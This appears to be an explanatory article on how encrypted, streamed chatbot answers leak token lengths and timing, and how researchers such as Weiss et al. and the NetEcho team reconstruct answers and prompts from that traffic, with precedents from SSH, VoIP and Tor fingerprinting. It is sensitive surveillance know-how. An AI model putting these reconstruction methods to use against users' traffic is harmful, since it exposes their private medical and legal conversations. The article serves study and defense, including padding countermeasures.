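# What streamed language model outputs reveal to observers, and which defenses work

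## What can an observer see when an encrypted answer is streamed?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run these models on remote servers, and people ask them about private matters such as rashes, divorces and confidential emails. The answer comes back over the internet in encrypted form, usually in many small pieces sent while the model is still writing the rest. Someone who records that traffic can't read the words, but can see the size of each piece, when it passed, and its place in the sequence.

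Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, which means that information escapes through how a system behaves, such as its timing, rather than through the content of its messages. Streaming creates an unusually fine-grained side channel because a piece of the answer often contains at most one word.

### From prompt to screen

Language models process text in tokens, units that are often a word and sometimes part of one. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "tokenize", which can split into "token" and "ize". A space usually belongs to the same token as the word that follows it, while commas and full stops tend to be separate tokens. The splitting rules differ between models. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's tokenizer splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability", while OpenAI's splits it into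 "se", "ver" and "ability". The large vendors publish their tokenizers because customers who build on their models need them.

When a user submits a prompt, the server passes it to the model, which processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. From then on it goes one token at a time. If P is the prompt and r₁, r₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the model picks each rᵢ from the distribution

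p(rᵢ | P, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the model must generate them one at a time, in order. An answer of several hundred tokens therefore takes several hundred steps.

The server could wait until the last token is ready and then send the whole answer at once. OpenAI's programming interface (API), through which other software uses its models, does this by default. OpenAI's developer guide, *Streaming responses*, explains that long outputs take time and that streaming lets a program print or process the beginning while the model continues. This matters a good deal for a chat product, where the user would otherwise be looking at an empty screen.

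Servers commonly stream answers using server-sent events, in which the server opens one long response and keeps adding short messages to it. Each message holds the new text inside a wrapper of field names, punctuation and other metadata. OpenAI's guide shows a joke arriving as "Why", then " don't", then " scientists", and so on. The user's browser or app discards the wrapper and adds the text to what is already on the screen.

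Services differ in how much text they put in each message. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) estimated tokens per message for 28 models, using the average number of characters per token. The estimate was one for most of the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 4.4 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, 6 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and about 55 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues instead counted tokens per network packet. They found one per packet in DeepSeek's web chat, one to three in its API, and two in 98% of the packets from OpenAI's GPT-4o API. A packet can carry more than one message, which would explain why the two studies' figures for OpenAI differ.

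### Why encryption leaves the size visible

Before a message leaves the server, TLS encrypts it. TLS is the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar, and it sends data in units called records. A record has a short header, which travels in the clear and states the record's length, followed by an encrypted body. Rescorla (2026), in *RFC 9846*, the current specification of TLS 1.3, defines that length exactly:

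record length = content + padding + 1 + cipher expansion

The single byte marks the type of content. The expansion is what the cipher adds, chiefly a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Padding consists of meaningless bytes that a sender may add to disguise the size, and if the sender adds none, that term is zero. For a given connection the last two terms are then fixed as well, which leaves the relation in the simpler form that McDonald and Bar Or use:

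size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The ciphers in modern TLS encrypt data of any size without rounding up its length, so one more letter in the message means one more byte in the record. Some older ciphers worked in blocks of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes, and rounded every message up to the next multiple, which would have made differences of a letter or two harder to detect.

Rescorla states that TLS is susceptible to attacks that use the length and timing of encrypted packets. These attacks do not require breaking the encryption. TLS provides a padding mechanism but no policy for using it, leaving that choice to applications. Rescorla warns that robust defenses will probably add delay and extra traffic.

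TLS lets a sender split one message over several records or merge several messages into one. But streaming services try to send each piece of text immediately, and Zhang and colleagues report that this usually produces one record for each token or group of tokens. Some services use QUIC, a newer transport protocol with its own packets. Weiss and colleagues found that packet sizes in ChatGPT's QUIC traffic also depend on token length.

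### One short sentence, piece by piece

Suppose an entire answer is "Because they make up everything!", the punchline of the joke in OpenAI's guide. The guide shows it as six tokens.

Calculating the packet sizes in the example requires the length of everything that surrounds the token. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* provides a measurement. The company, which hosts AI models on its large network, recorded an answer about Portugal from its own service before it added a defense. The packet with "Port" had a length of 95, and the packet with "ug" had a length of 93. Subtracting the four letters and the two letters leaves 91 in both cases.

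Some services send only the new token in each message. Others resend the whole text so far with the new token at the end. With a constant of 91 bytes, the two designs produce these sizes:

| Token (with its leading space) | Token length | Size if only the new token is sent | Size if all text so far is resent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because" | 7 | 98 | 98 |
| " they" | 5 | 96 | 103 |
| " make" | 5 | 96 | 108 |
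| " up" | 3 | 94 | 111 |
| " everything" | 11 | 102 | 122 |
| "!" | 1 | 92 | 123 |

In the first design, an observer subtracts 91 from each message size to get the token length. In the second, the observer subtracts the size of the previous message, so the length of " they" is 103 − 98 = 5, and the constant 91 is needed only for the first token. Both methods give the same token lengths of 7, 5, 5, 3, 11 and 1, so resending the text uses more bandwidth without hiding them.

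Many other sentences would produce the same list of six numbers, since tokens such as " they" and " make" have the same length. But Weiss and colleagues showed that a language model trained on such lists can often guess the topic and sometimes the wording. An observer can also infer some structure without a model. A token of length one is almost certainly punctuation, because even the word "a" normally includes the space before it and so has length two.

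When a service sends several tokens in one message, an observer can learn only their combined length. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an 804-byte packet from DeepSeek's API, which adds a 264-byte wrapper to each token. Three wrappers take up 792 bytes, so the packet held three tokens totaling twelve characters, but the observer can't tell how long each token was.

### Timing and order

Size is one signal. The second is time, which anyone can measure with a clock and no knowledge of the encryption at all. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, describe the two quantities that matter. Time to first token is the delay between sending the prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. It covers any wait in the server's queue and the processing of the prompt. The inter-token gap is the time between one token and the next, and mostly follows the pace at which the model generates. For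 an answer of N tokens,

total time = time to first token + gap₂ + gap₃ + … + gap_N

where gapᵢ is the wait between token i − 1 and token i. Had the six tokens of the punchline come with a first delay of 400 milliseconds and gaps of 30, 30, 10, 40 and 30 (numbers invented for the illustration), the answer would have taken 540 milliseconds.

The delay before the first token and the gaps between later tokens depend on more than the load on the machine. Prefix caching shortens the first delay by reusing stored computation from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Speculative decoding makes the gaps uneven. The server guesses several tokens with little computation and keeps those the main model confirms, so easy stretches of text arrive in bursts.

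Timing is noisier than size, because network congestion can delay a record but does not change the length of a token. Its quality also varies by service. Zhang and colleagues sent the same queries twice and compared the traffic. The two DeepSeek recordings differed only slightly. With OpenAI's models, a small share of queries produced sudden bursts of packets that did not recur in the same way, and the researchers could not recover a stable grouping of tokens from those bursts.

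The third signal is order, which people easily overlook because it seems to come automatically with the other two. Sorting the six sizes in the table preserves the total, the number of tokens and their average length, but the sorted list no longer shows that a long word came directly before a lone punctuation mark. Details like this distinguish one sentence from another. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) treats ordering as a separate family of features, alongside others such as packet size, timing and bursts. When a customer has several requests open at once, an observer can also see the order in which the answers return.

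### Two observers

Who is in a position to collect these signals? The literature has two quite different people in mind.

The network observer sits on the path between user and service. McDonald and Bar Or give internet providers, government agencies and somebody on the same coffee-shop WiFi as examples. Pouryousef and colleagues represent the observer's record as a list of triples (tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ), which give the time, size and direction of each packet. The observer cannot decrypt the packets and, in these studies, does not alter them. In practice the observer also sees the network addresses at both ends, and so can often tell that the traffic belongs to a particular AI service. Pouryousef and colleagues left addresses out of their data to test what the traffic pattern alone reveals.

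A network observer learns much less about the question than about the answer. A user's prompt is normally sent as one message, so the observer can see roughly how long it is but nothing about its individual tokens. The observer can only infer more about the prompt indirectly, from the answer.

Studies usually assume the network observer has two further advantages. First, the observer can collect examples by opening an account with the same service, asking questions, and recording the traffic of answers whose text is known, which is cheap and realistic. Second, the observer can tell where one exchange stops and the next begins. Pouryousef and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it may be harder to meet on a connection that carries other traffic at the same time.

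A fellow customer uses the service like everyone else. Yan and Zhang specify that this observer can open several accounts, choose and repeat prompts freely, send them in carefully timed batches, and measure the delay before each answer starts and every gap within it. The observer cannot see other users' prompts, answers or packets, or the server's memory. Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of leak, since fellow customers read their own answers in plain text. The leak arises because customers share machines. If one person's prompt changes how quickly the server handles another's, through a cache or a queue, the second person can notice the difference.

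The same person may be both a network observer and a fellow customer. Zhang and colleagues imagine a curious coworker who uses the same AI application as a colleague, collects examples from it, and monitors their shared network. The distinction still matters a great deal for defenses, because disguising record sizes does nothing against a fellow customer, and giving each customer a separate cache doesn't change the record sizes.

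### How studies score the guesses

Most experiments in this field train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled recordings and assigns labels to new ones. Suppose an observer has 1,000 recorded conversations, of which 10 concern a sensitive topic. The classifier flags 8 conversations, and 6 of them concern the topic. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, is 6/8 or 75%. Its recall, the share of conversations on the topic that it flagged, is 6/10 or 60%.

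Precision depends heavily on how rare the targets are. The classifier in the example raised 2 false alarms among 990 harmless conversations. At that rate, it would raise about 202 false alarms in a set of 100,000 conversations with the same 10 targets. Recall would still be 60%, but precision would drop to 6/208, or just under 3%. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 ordinary conversations per target, though they advise reading that projection conservatively.

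A classifier normally gives each conversation a score, and the observer chooses how high the score must be to flag it. A stricter threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier reaches 100%. Its chance level is the share of targets in the test data, which is 1% for the 1,000 conversations above. McDonald and Bar Or collected up to 10,000 recordings on their target topic and 11,716 on other subjects, so about 46% were targets, and they put the chance level at 50%. An AUPRC of 75% is therefore a modest result in their data, though it would be an excellent one if targets were rare.

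For tasks with several classes, such as telling ten models apart, Pouryousef and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class. In their closed-world tests, every recording belonged to a class the classifier had trained on. With six equally common categories of prompt, random guessing is right one time in six. Real traffic also contains conversations that fit none of the six categories, and a closed-world classifier must still assign those to one of the six.

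## What had traffic analysis already shown before chatbots?

For two decades before chatbots began streaming their answers, researchers had used traffic analysis to infer what people typed, said and watched from the size, timing and order of encrypted packets. Chatbot studies use many of the same methods, and they are subject to the same long-running debate about whether laboratory results hold in ordinary use.

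### Typing and talking

SSH is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer and typing commands on it. It normally sends each keystroke immediately in its own packet, so the gaps between packets follow the gaps between keystrokes. Song, Wagner and Tian (2001), in *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH*, measured how much those gaps reveal about what was typed. They had a user type 142 pairs of characters, 30 to 40 times each. Pairs typed with alternating hands took less than 150 milliseconds. Pairs typed with a single finger took longer, as did pairs of a letter and a number typed with the same hand.

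To put a figure on the leak, they calculated the average drop in an observer's uncertainty, known as mutual information:

I(q; y) = H(q) − H(q | y)

Here q is the pair, y is the delay, and H is uncertainty in bits. With 142 equally likely pairs, H(q) is log₂ 142, or about 7.1 bits, and knowing the delay reduced that by about 1.2 bits. That is far too little to identify a pair, but an eight-character password contains seven overlapping pairs, so an observer can combine the information from seven delays.

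Song and colleagues then tested ten random passwords of that length, drawn from a reduced set of characters. A program ranked all the possible passwords by how well they fitted the timings. The correct one was on average 2.7% of the way down the list, with a median of about 1%. Song and colleagues say this takes a fiftieth of the work of exhaustive search, which goes through half the list on average. The median supports that figure, but the mean gives a factor of less than 20. Timings from one person also helped to find another person's password, though very unevenly. In a test with four users, the correct password was between 0.1% and 62% of the way down the list. Song and colleagues expected the method to work on ordinary text too, but did not try it. Six weeks after the conference, the CERT Coordination Center's *Weaknesses in the SSH protocol simplify brute-force attacks against passwords*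 (2001) listed the problem as a vulnerability in SSH itself.

Packet sizes can reveal what is said in an encrypted internet phone call. The software cuts speech into slices, typically of 20 milliseconds, and compresses each one into a packet. Many compression schemes save bandwidth by using fewer bits for simple sounds, such as an "f", than for vowels, and the standard encryption for such calls left those lengths unchanged. In 2008, Wright, Ballard and colleagues used the lengths to search encrypted calls for particular sentences (*Spot me if you can*).

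The researchers could search for a sentence without having a recording of it. They looked up its phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) in a pronunciation dictionary and strung together packet sizes that other speakers had produced for those sounds. They used many such synthetic sequences to train a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that can recognize a sequence even when some items are missing or extra. In a test with 122 target sentences and simulated conversations from 168 speakers, the program found 50% of the occurrences, and 51% of its alarms were correct. It found 99% of the occurrences of "Young children should avoid exposure to contagious diseases" and raised no false alarms for that sentence. It did much worse on short phrases because a short run of sizes easily turns up by chance in other speech.

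Average recall fell from 50% to 39% when noise made up a tenth of the sound, and to 22% when it made up a quarter. An attacker would also have to fix the alarm threshold in advance. When Wright and colleagues did this, they got 32% recall at 75% precision. Rounding every packet up to a multiple of 128 bits cut recall to 15%, which is good evidence that the packet sizes carried the information.

The previous attack could only find sentences the observer had chosen in advance. In *Phonotactic Reconstruction of Encrypted VoIP Conversations*, White, Matthews and colleagues (2011) tried to produce a transcript from packet sizes alone. Their program divided the sequence of sizes into phonemes, guessed each phoneme, and used a language model to replace unlikely sequences with more likely ones. It then grouped the phonemes into words and matched each word to the closest dictionary entry.

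White and colleagues scored the transcripts with a measure from machine translation, where a score above 0.5 generally means that a reader can understand the text. In two tests, each using one sentence read by all 630 speakers in the collection, 91% and 98% of the transcripts scored above 0.5. When the sentences varied, only 2.3% did. One of the best transcripts rendered "Change involves the displacement of form" as "Codes involves the displacement of aim". Even that 2.3% came from tests in which the program was given the start of each phoneme and word. In a small trial without that help, the best tenth of transcripts averaged 0.19, compared with more than 0.45 with it. White and colleagues reasonably argue that an encrypted call shouldn't allow even a partial reconstruction, but the method was still a weak way to listen in on an unknown conversation.

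### Forms, menus and half-typed words

Web applications leak information because their responses depend on what the user has just done. *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2010) examined leading services for health records, tax returns and investments, along with the main search engines. The health service sent a new list of suggested illnesses after every letter the user typed, and the size of the list revealed the letter. Of the 26 possible first letters, only "h" and "m" produced responses of equal size, and the second letter nearly always showed which of the two the user had typed. A page for finding doctors offered 94 specialties, and in the city tested, each one returned a response of a different size.

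The tax program leaked users' income in a less obvious way, through the sequence of questions it asked. An observer could not work out the amount from the forms where users entered it, because they had too many fields of varying length. But the program later used the income to decide what to ask next. Someone with an income above $145,000 could not deduct student loan interest, so the program skipped the question about interest paid, making the exchange one step shorter. An observer who followed several such branches could place the family's income within a range. Disguising message sizes would not have hidden the missing step.

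Chen and colleagues describe this as shrinking an ambiguity set, the set of inputs that an observer still can't tell apart. If there are k possibilities at the start, the first response divides them by some factor α and the later responses by a further factor β, which leaves

k / (αβ).

Since the factors multiply, a series of weak clues can identify an input that none of them would reveal alone. Chen and colleagues traced the problem to features that made web applications pleasant to use, especially their response to every click and typed letter. Encryption did little to help, since 20 of the 22 important encrypted websites they checked relied entirely on a cipher that did not round up message sizes.

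### Films and websites

Video services divide a film into segments of a few seconds and use more data for busy scenes than for quiet ones. The player fetches a segment, waits, and fetches the next, so the traffic comes in bursts that vary in size with the scene. *Beauty and the Burst* (Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer, 2017) demonstrated this with a video that switched every 45 seconds between an iguana fleeing from snakes and an iguana resting. The bursts grew and shrank on the same schedule.

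For the main Netflix test, the researchers recorded the traffic from the first minute of 100 titles, 100 times each, and trained a convolutional neural network, a kind of classifier that finds useful patterns in a sequence without a person choosing them first. It identified 98% of the test recordings correctly. When they accepted only confident matches, recall was 93%, with one false alarm in more than 2,200 matches. In a test with ten titles, a classifier trained on a campus connection was also 98% accurate on a home connection.

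Björklund and Duvignau (2025), in *Endangered Privacy*, extended this to 242,000 videos, the complete catalogs of Amazon Prime Video, Max and the Swedish service SVT Play. They did not have to watch the videos, because a player can look up the size of every segment before playback starts. Their system needed 60 to 90 seconds of traffic from any point in a video to identify it, and was over 99.5% accurate.

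Website fingerprinting applies the same idea to web pages, which differ in their text, images and scripts. Much of this research concerns Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit. The first attack on Tor relied on packet lengths and identified the right site among 775 only 3% of the time, because Tor sends data in cells of a fixed 512 bytes. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) reviews the attacks that followed, which used features that fixed-size cells don't hide, such as how many cells travel in each direction and how they bunch together. By 2011 accuracy on the same data had reached 55%, and later attacks reached about 90%. One of those later studies found that simple packet counts revealed more than the finer details of order and timing.

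People had designed all of those features by hand. Sirinam and Juarez instead gave a convolutional network the traffic in a simple format and let it learn its own. With 95 sites and 1,000 recorded visits to each, the network was 98.3% accurate. Its accuracy was still 90% against WTF-PAD, a padding defense that Tor's developers had been considering.

In each of these cases, the content affected the pattern of the traffic and encryption left much of that pattern intact, so a classifier with enough labeled examples could learn to infer the content from the traffic. In most of them, the pattern came from an effort to make the service faster or cheaper. Tor is the exception. Its designers removed one signal, which made the content much harder to infer for some years, until researchers learned to use the other signals.

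### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

Critics of website fingerprinting objected to how the attacks were tested, not to the idea that traffic has a shape. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* explains that a closed-world test simulates people who use Tor only to visit a small set of censored pages. In 2014, *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, by Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, challenged a wider set of assumptions, about users' settings, attackers' abilities and the Web itself. They ran the attack in conditions where those assumptions fail and identified browsing habits, location and software version as among the important variables.

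Marc Juarez, the first author of that critique, later co-wrote *Deep Fingerprinting*, which is unusually open about its assumptions. It assumes that the observer can separate one visit from the user's other traffic, which is straightforward only for whoever runs the first Tor relay on the route. It also notes that nearly all such studies train and test on home pages, although people spend much of their time on a site's other pages.

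Unseen sites cause a further difficulty when visits to the targeted sites are rare. One earlier attack that Sirinam and Juarez review detected 86% of visits to targeted sites and wrongly flagged 0.6% of visits to others. If one visit in a thousand goes to a targeted site, only about 12.5% of the attack's alarms are correct.

Researchers responded to this criticism partly by running larger and harder tests. Sirinam and Juarez added 20,000 sites that the attacker was not looking for, and their neural network reached 99% precision and 94% recall. This shows that such attacks can work outside a closed world. But precision depends on the mix of visits in the test, so the result doesn't establish how reliably the attack would identify visits to rare targets.

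Schuster and colleagues tried to eliminate almost all false alarms, even if that meant missing some targets. Their YouTube classifier raised no false alarms in testing and still had 98.8% recall. To estimate how often false alarms might still occur, they used a simpler matching method to compare the burst patterns of more than two million pairs of videos, and found no pair that the method would confuse. They concluded that the chance of a mix-up was probably no more than two in a million. At that rate, if the target is equally rare, only about half of alarms are correct.

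An observer with a record of every video a service offers avoids much of the problem. Björklund and Duvignau point out that any video stream from that service must then match something in the collection, so the closed-world assumption holds in practice. Such a record is much harder to build for YouTube, which has an estimated 10 billion videos or more, or for the Web as a whole, where pages also keep changing. Attackers have kept working on these weak points. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) cites papers on noisy traffic and on sites that drift away from the examples a classifier learned from. Accuracy figures from one setting therefore can't be applied to another without comparing how many possibilities each has and how many of them the observer has already seen.

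### Where streamed answers fit

Among the older cases, internet calls are probably the most similar to streamed chatbot answers. In both, the sender encrypts and transmits small units as soon as they are ready, without hiding their differences in length. An observer can use a published tokenizer much as Wright and colleagues used a pronunciation dictionary, and White and colleagues were already using a language model to correct uncertain guesses. Chatbots are easier targets in some respects. A given token always has the same number of characters, whereas the packet sizes for a phoneme vary between speakers. Wright and colleagues also found longer phrases easier to spot, and a chatbot answer can be several hundred tokens long.

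Films and websites are a less reliable guide to chatbot traffic. Every viewer who watches a film at the same quality receives the same segments, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, so no observer can record a complete catalog of answers. An observer must instead recover the words themselves or learn what the answers on a topic have in common. The second approach is again harder when the target topic is rare.

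The tax program is a precedent for inferring a user's question from the answer, because observers could infer income from the questions that followed the form rather than from the form itself.

The source of timing has changed more, from a person's typing in SSH to the server in a streamed answer. Even so, there is a partial precedent for one customer learning about another through a shared machine. Schuster and colleagues showed that code on a web page could estimate the traffic bursts of a film playing on another device in the same home by measuring congestion on their shared connection, without seeing any of the film's packets.

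## Can the words of an answer be recovered from the sizes of its pieces?

The researchers who tried to transcribe encrypted phone calls in 2011 rarely recovered a readable sentence from packet sizes. Streamed answers should be an easier target, and two studies have tried to recover their text. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues worked mainly from the lengths of individual tokens. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues also worked from coarser traffic, in which several tokens share a message, and tried to recover the user's prompt as well. Both studies had some success, but how much depends heavily on how recovery is defined.

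### What the lengths leave open

The observer has a sequence of token lengths T = [t₁, …, tₙ] and wants the tokens R = [r₁, …, rₙ], where

tᵢ = |rᵢ|,

the number of characters in rᵢ. On its face this looks hopeless. Weiss and colleagues give the sentence "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun in the first blank and a five-letter noun in the second. English has at least 880 nouns of four letters and 905 of five, so there are 880 × 905 = 796,400 ways to complete it (the paper misprints the product as 795,600). That is for two unknown words. In the data they used, a sentence averaged 17.5 tokens and an answer had 12 or 13 sentences, and the possibilities multiply with every token.

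The possibilities are far from equally likely, though. "She has a rash and a fever" fits the blanks, and so does "She has a yurt and a banjo", but only the first is likely to turn up in an answer about a sick child. Since a text fixes its own token lengths, the observed lengths can only rule texts out. The relative odds of the texts that remain stay as they were:

p(R | T) = p(R) / (sum of p(R′) over every text R′ that fits T)

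for any R that fits, and zero for the rest. The observer therefore needs a good estimate of p(R), the probability of a text before anyone looks at the traffic, and language models are built to estimate just that.

Earlier sentences narrow the choice further. If the last sentence explained how to apply an itch cream, the next may well say how often to use it. Weiss and colleagues write this as p(Rᵢ | Tᵢ, R̂ᵢ₋₁), where R̂ᵢ₋₁ is the observer's guess at the previous sentence. A wrong guess can cause an error in the next one.

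Chatbots also reuse phrases and formats. GPT-4 often began recipes with "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for" and answered personal questions with a stock disclaimer about being a language model. Lists have recognizable patterns of numbers and line breaks. Some names, such as "Yellowstone National Park", have such a distinctive sequence of lengths that the attack often recovered them exactly, regardless of context. An observer can learn these patterns by collecting answers from the same assistant. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack because the attacker has examples of the text that goes with the traffic.

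### The 2024 experiment

Weiss and colleagues treated the problem as translation from token lengths into text. They trained two copies of T5, a Google language model built for tasks of this kind. One copy reconstructed the opening of an answer, and the other reconstructed the rest, using the previous guess as context. Each copy produced several candidates for a stretch of text, and the researchers kept the one the model gave the highest probability. Training took about two days for the first copy and ten for the second.

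The text came from UltraChat, a public collection of 1.5 million chatbot conversations. The researchers used the first answer from each of the 570,000 conversations about general questions. They set aside 10,000 answers for testing, and dropped any test prompt that shared its first eight words, or all of its words, with a training prompt. They cut the answers into segments of roughly a sentence.

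To score a guess, they used a separate model to turn the original and the guess into vectors a and b that represent their meaning, and computed the cosine similarity

φ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. To decide what score should count as a breach of privacy, they showed 50 pairs of original and guessed sentences to 100 people and asked whether the guess revealed the content or topic of the original "in any way". Above a score of about 0.5, most people said yes. That became the threshold for inferring the topic, and a score above 0.9 counted as accurate reconstruction.

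By these criteria the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of answers and inferred the topic of 53%. Those are the figures in the paper's abstract, which attributes them to an assistant's responses. The detailed results show that they apply to the first segment only:

| Part of the answer | Topic inferred (φ > 0.5) | Accurate (φ > 0.9) | Identical in every character |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 52.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
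| First two segments | 44.8% | 20.0% | 6.5% |
| First five segments | 38.5% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| First ten segments | 37.5% | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| Whole answer | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

Weiss and colleagues concentrate on the opening because it often gives away the confidential topic by itself. In one of their examples, the answer begins by announcing the legal considerations for couples thinking about divorce. The guess had "someone" instead of "couples" and "potential" instead of "important", but it still revealed what the user had asked about. Openings are also easier to guess because assistants use most of their stock phrases there. A good guess at the opening helped with the rest of the answer, and when it scored above 0.6, the guess at the whole answer generally passed the threshold too.

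Many accounts of this work cite figures of 29% and 55%, which come from the March 2024 preprint that Cloudflare quoted when it announced its defense. Rigby's *Hackers Can Read Private AI-Assistant Chats Even Though They're Encrypted*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, describes the 29% as responses inferred with perfect word accuracy. The published rates of exact recovery are much lower, at about one in eight for openings and about one in a hundred for whole answers.

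### A right topic with the wrong words

Reconstructions that scored above 0.5 counted as successes, and they ranged from exact copies to sentences with a different meaning. The attack reproduced "The most common signs and symptoms of depression in young adults include:" exactly. It turned "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function" into a sentence about sleep patterns, which scored 0.66. It also turned a sentence about foods that help with mental focus and productivity into one about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation, which scored 0.53. When it turned advice for team leaders into advice for film studios, the result scored 0.44 and counted as a failure.

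The survey probably overstates the attack's success in these borderline cases. Participants saw the original next to the guess, so they could recognize what the two had in common, whereas an observer sees only the guess. An observer who reads a guess that certain foods help with weight loss correctly learns that the answer was about food, but is wrong about why the user asked.

Longer reconstructions mix the two kinds of result. In one answer about self-compassion, the guess scored 0.93 and got the headings of all six pieces of advice right, apart from their numbering. But under the second heading, the original had "self-care activities" and "giving yourself a compliment", while the guess had "resuming activities" and "simply avoiding a temptation". An observer would know what kind of help the user wanted, but could not rely on the wording of any line in the guess.

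The observer also can't tell which lines are right because, as Cloudflare points out, an attacker has no original text to compare the guess with. Cloudflare adds that the attacker is as likely to get a nearly perfect sentence as one in which only the conjunctions match, but this is an overstatement, since the attack recovered 27% of openings accurately. The model's confidence also gives some guidance. Weiss and colleagues found that choosing the candidate with the highest confidence did almost as well as using the true answer to choose the best of the leading candidates. But this helps to choose among guesses for one segment, and all of them may be bad.

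### Where the attack did worse

Training on the target assistant's own answers mattered most. When Weiss and colleagues trained the same kind of model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers, its success rate on openings fell from 53% to 5%. A general-purpose language model with no training on token lengths succeeded 0.07% of the time. The regularity of English was therefore not enough, at least for the models they used, and most of the attack's success came from the assistant's predictable writing.

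The subject mattered too. Success on openings dropped to 28% when the researchers tested answers to prompts they had asked GPT-4 to invent on topics outside UltraChat. Within UltraChat, success varied little between subjects, which the researchers attributed partly to the collection's even mix of topics. A real observer interested in, say, one patient's unusual illness would have to think of that illness in advance or accept the lower rate.

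Cloudflare tried the attack using a notebook from the researchers. It reproduced the supplied examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other answers and other models. Cloudflare gave no figures, so the size of the drop is unclear, but the result is consistent with what the researchers found when they changed the training data.

All of the results so far used token lengths computed from text. The researchers also tested four services, where the lengths came from recorded traffic and were less tidy:

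- **ChatGPT in the browser.** The attack inferred the topic of 38% of openings at night and 36% during the day, when OpenAI's servers more often grouped tokens together.
- **Custom GPTs in OpenAI's marketplace.** The rates were 53% and 50%, about as good as on computed lengths.
- **OpenAI's API.** It sent tokens in pairs, and the rate was only 18%, even after the researchers retrained their model on paired data.
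- **Microsoft's Copilot in the browser.** Its first message included extra data of varying size, which hid the lengths of the first two tokens. The rate was 41% without grouping and 30% with it. With grouping, only 6% of openings scored above 0.9.

The researchers present the Copilot result as evidence that an attack trained on one assistant transfers to another. But their own survey of services lists GPT-4 as the model behind Copilot, so the attack transferred between two products with the same underlying model. The result doesn't show that an attack trained on GPT-4 could work on traffic from Claude or Gemini.

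The attack fails when an observer can't work out token lengths. Weiss and colleagues suggested that providers add random padding, send tokens in larger groups, or hold the answer until it is complete. Their tests assumed English text and no padding. Pairing tokens still left 18% of openings exposed, though the lower rate suggests how quickly the method weakens as the lengths get coarser. T5 is a small model by current standards, so these rates are not an upper limit on what token lengths reveal.

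### Going after the prompt as well

By 2025, the version of the attack for OpenAI's API no longer worked. It relied on every message holding exactly two tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that enough messages now held a different number to make it fail. They designed NetEcho to handle different token groupings without training a separate text-recovery model for each.

NetEcho uses a library of the observer's earlier conversations with the same application, each stored with its recorded traffic. It works out the likely topic of the victim's conversation, then finds the library conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model on the observer's own computer uses these as examples to write an answer whose lengths fit the victim's traffic. A second language model generates a prompt that might have led to that answer. The observer can then send this prompt to the application and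 compare the new traffic with the victim's. NetEcho adds close matches to the library and repeats the process up to three times.

The comparison at the end gives an attacker some of the feedback that Cloudflare said was missing. It can show that one guess fits better than another, but it can't confirm a guess, because different conversations can produce identical traffic. Across the test setups, the repeated rounds raised the similarity of the recovered text by 11% to 117%, depending on the measure.

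These gains depend on assumptions that favor the observer. The observer knows which model the victim is using, has access to the same application, and can ask it the same kind of question. The curious coworker Zhang and colleagues have in mind could plausibly meet all three conditions. The observer's library also covers the victim's subject closely. For the medical tests, the researchers turned records of synthetic patients into prompts that described symptoms and asked which disease on a list fitted best. The legal tests used contract clauses from US company filings. Each domain had ten topics.

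The researchers planned to use about 10,000 prompts per domain. They recorded about that many conversations with DeepSeek, but only about 5,000 with GPT-4o and with an open model they ran themselves. Each test used 100 victim conversations from the same datasets as the library, for a total of 1,200 over six setups and two domains. The attack cost $55 in fees. Recovering the 1,200 conversations took about 150 hours on graphics processors, and generating the conversations with the open model took another 80.

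### What does "70% recovered" measure?

Zhang and colleagues report recovering on average about 70% of the information in each conversation. In the medical tests, they recovered 65% of the information in answers and 80% in prompts. In the legal tests, they recovered 80% in answers and 55% in prompts. They counted an attempt as successful if its similarity to the original, averaged over prompt and answer, was at least 50%, and about 95% of attempts met that threshold.

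The percentages are similarity scores that combine three measures, which compare the characters, words and meaning of the recovered text with those of the original. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that an observer learns 70% of the facts or that 70% of the words are right.

Nor does a score start from zero. Two prompts that follow the same template, or two answers about the same disease, are alike before any attack begins. The study's own baseline shows how much this matters. Averaging its three measures over the six setups gives the following scores for the examples that NetEcho first fetched from its library, and for the text it finally produced:

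| | Fetched examples | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal answers | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |

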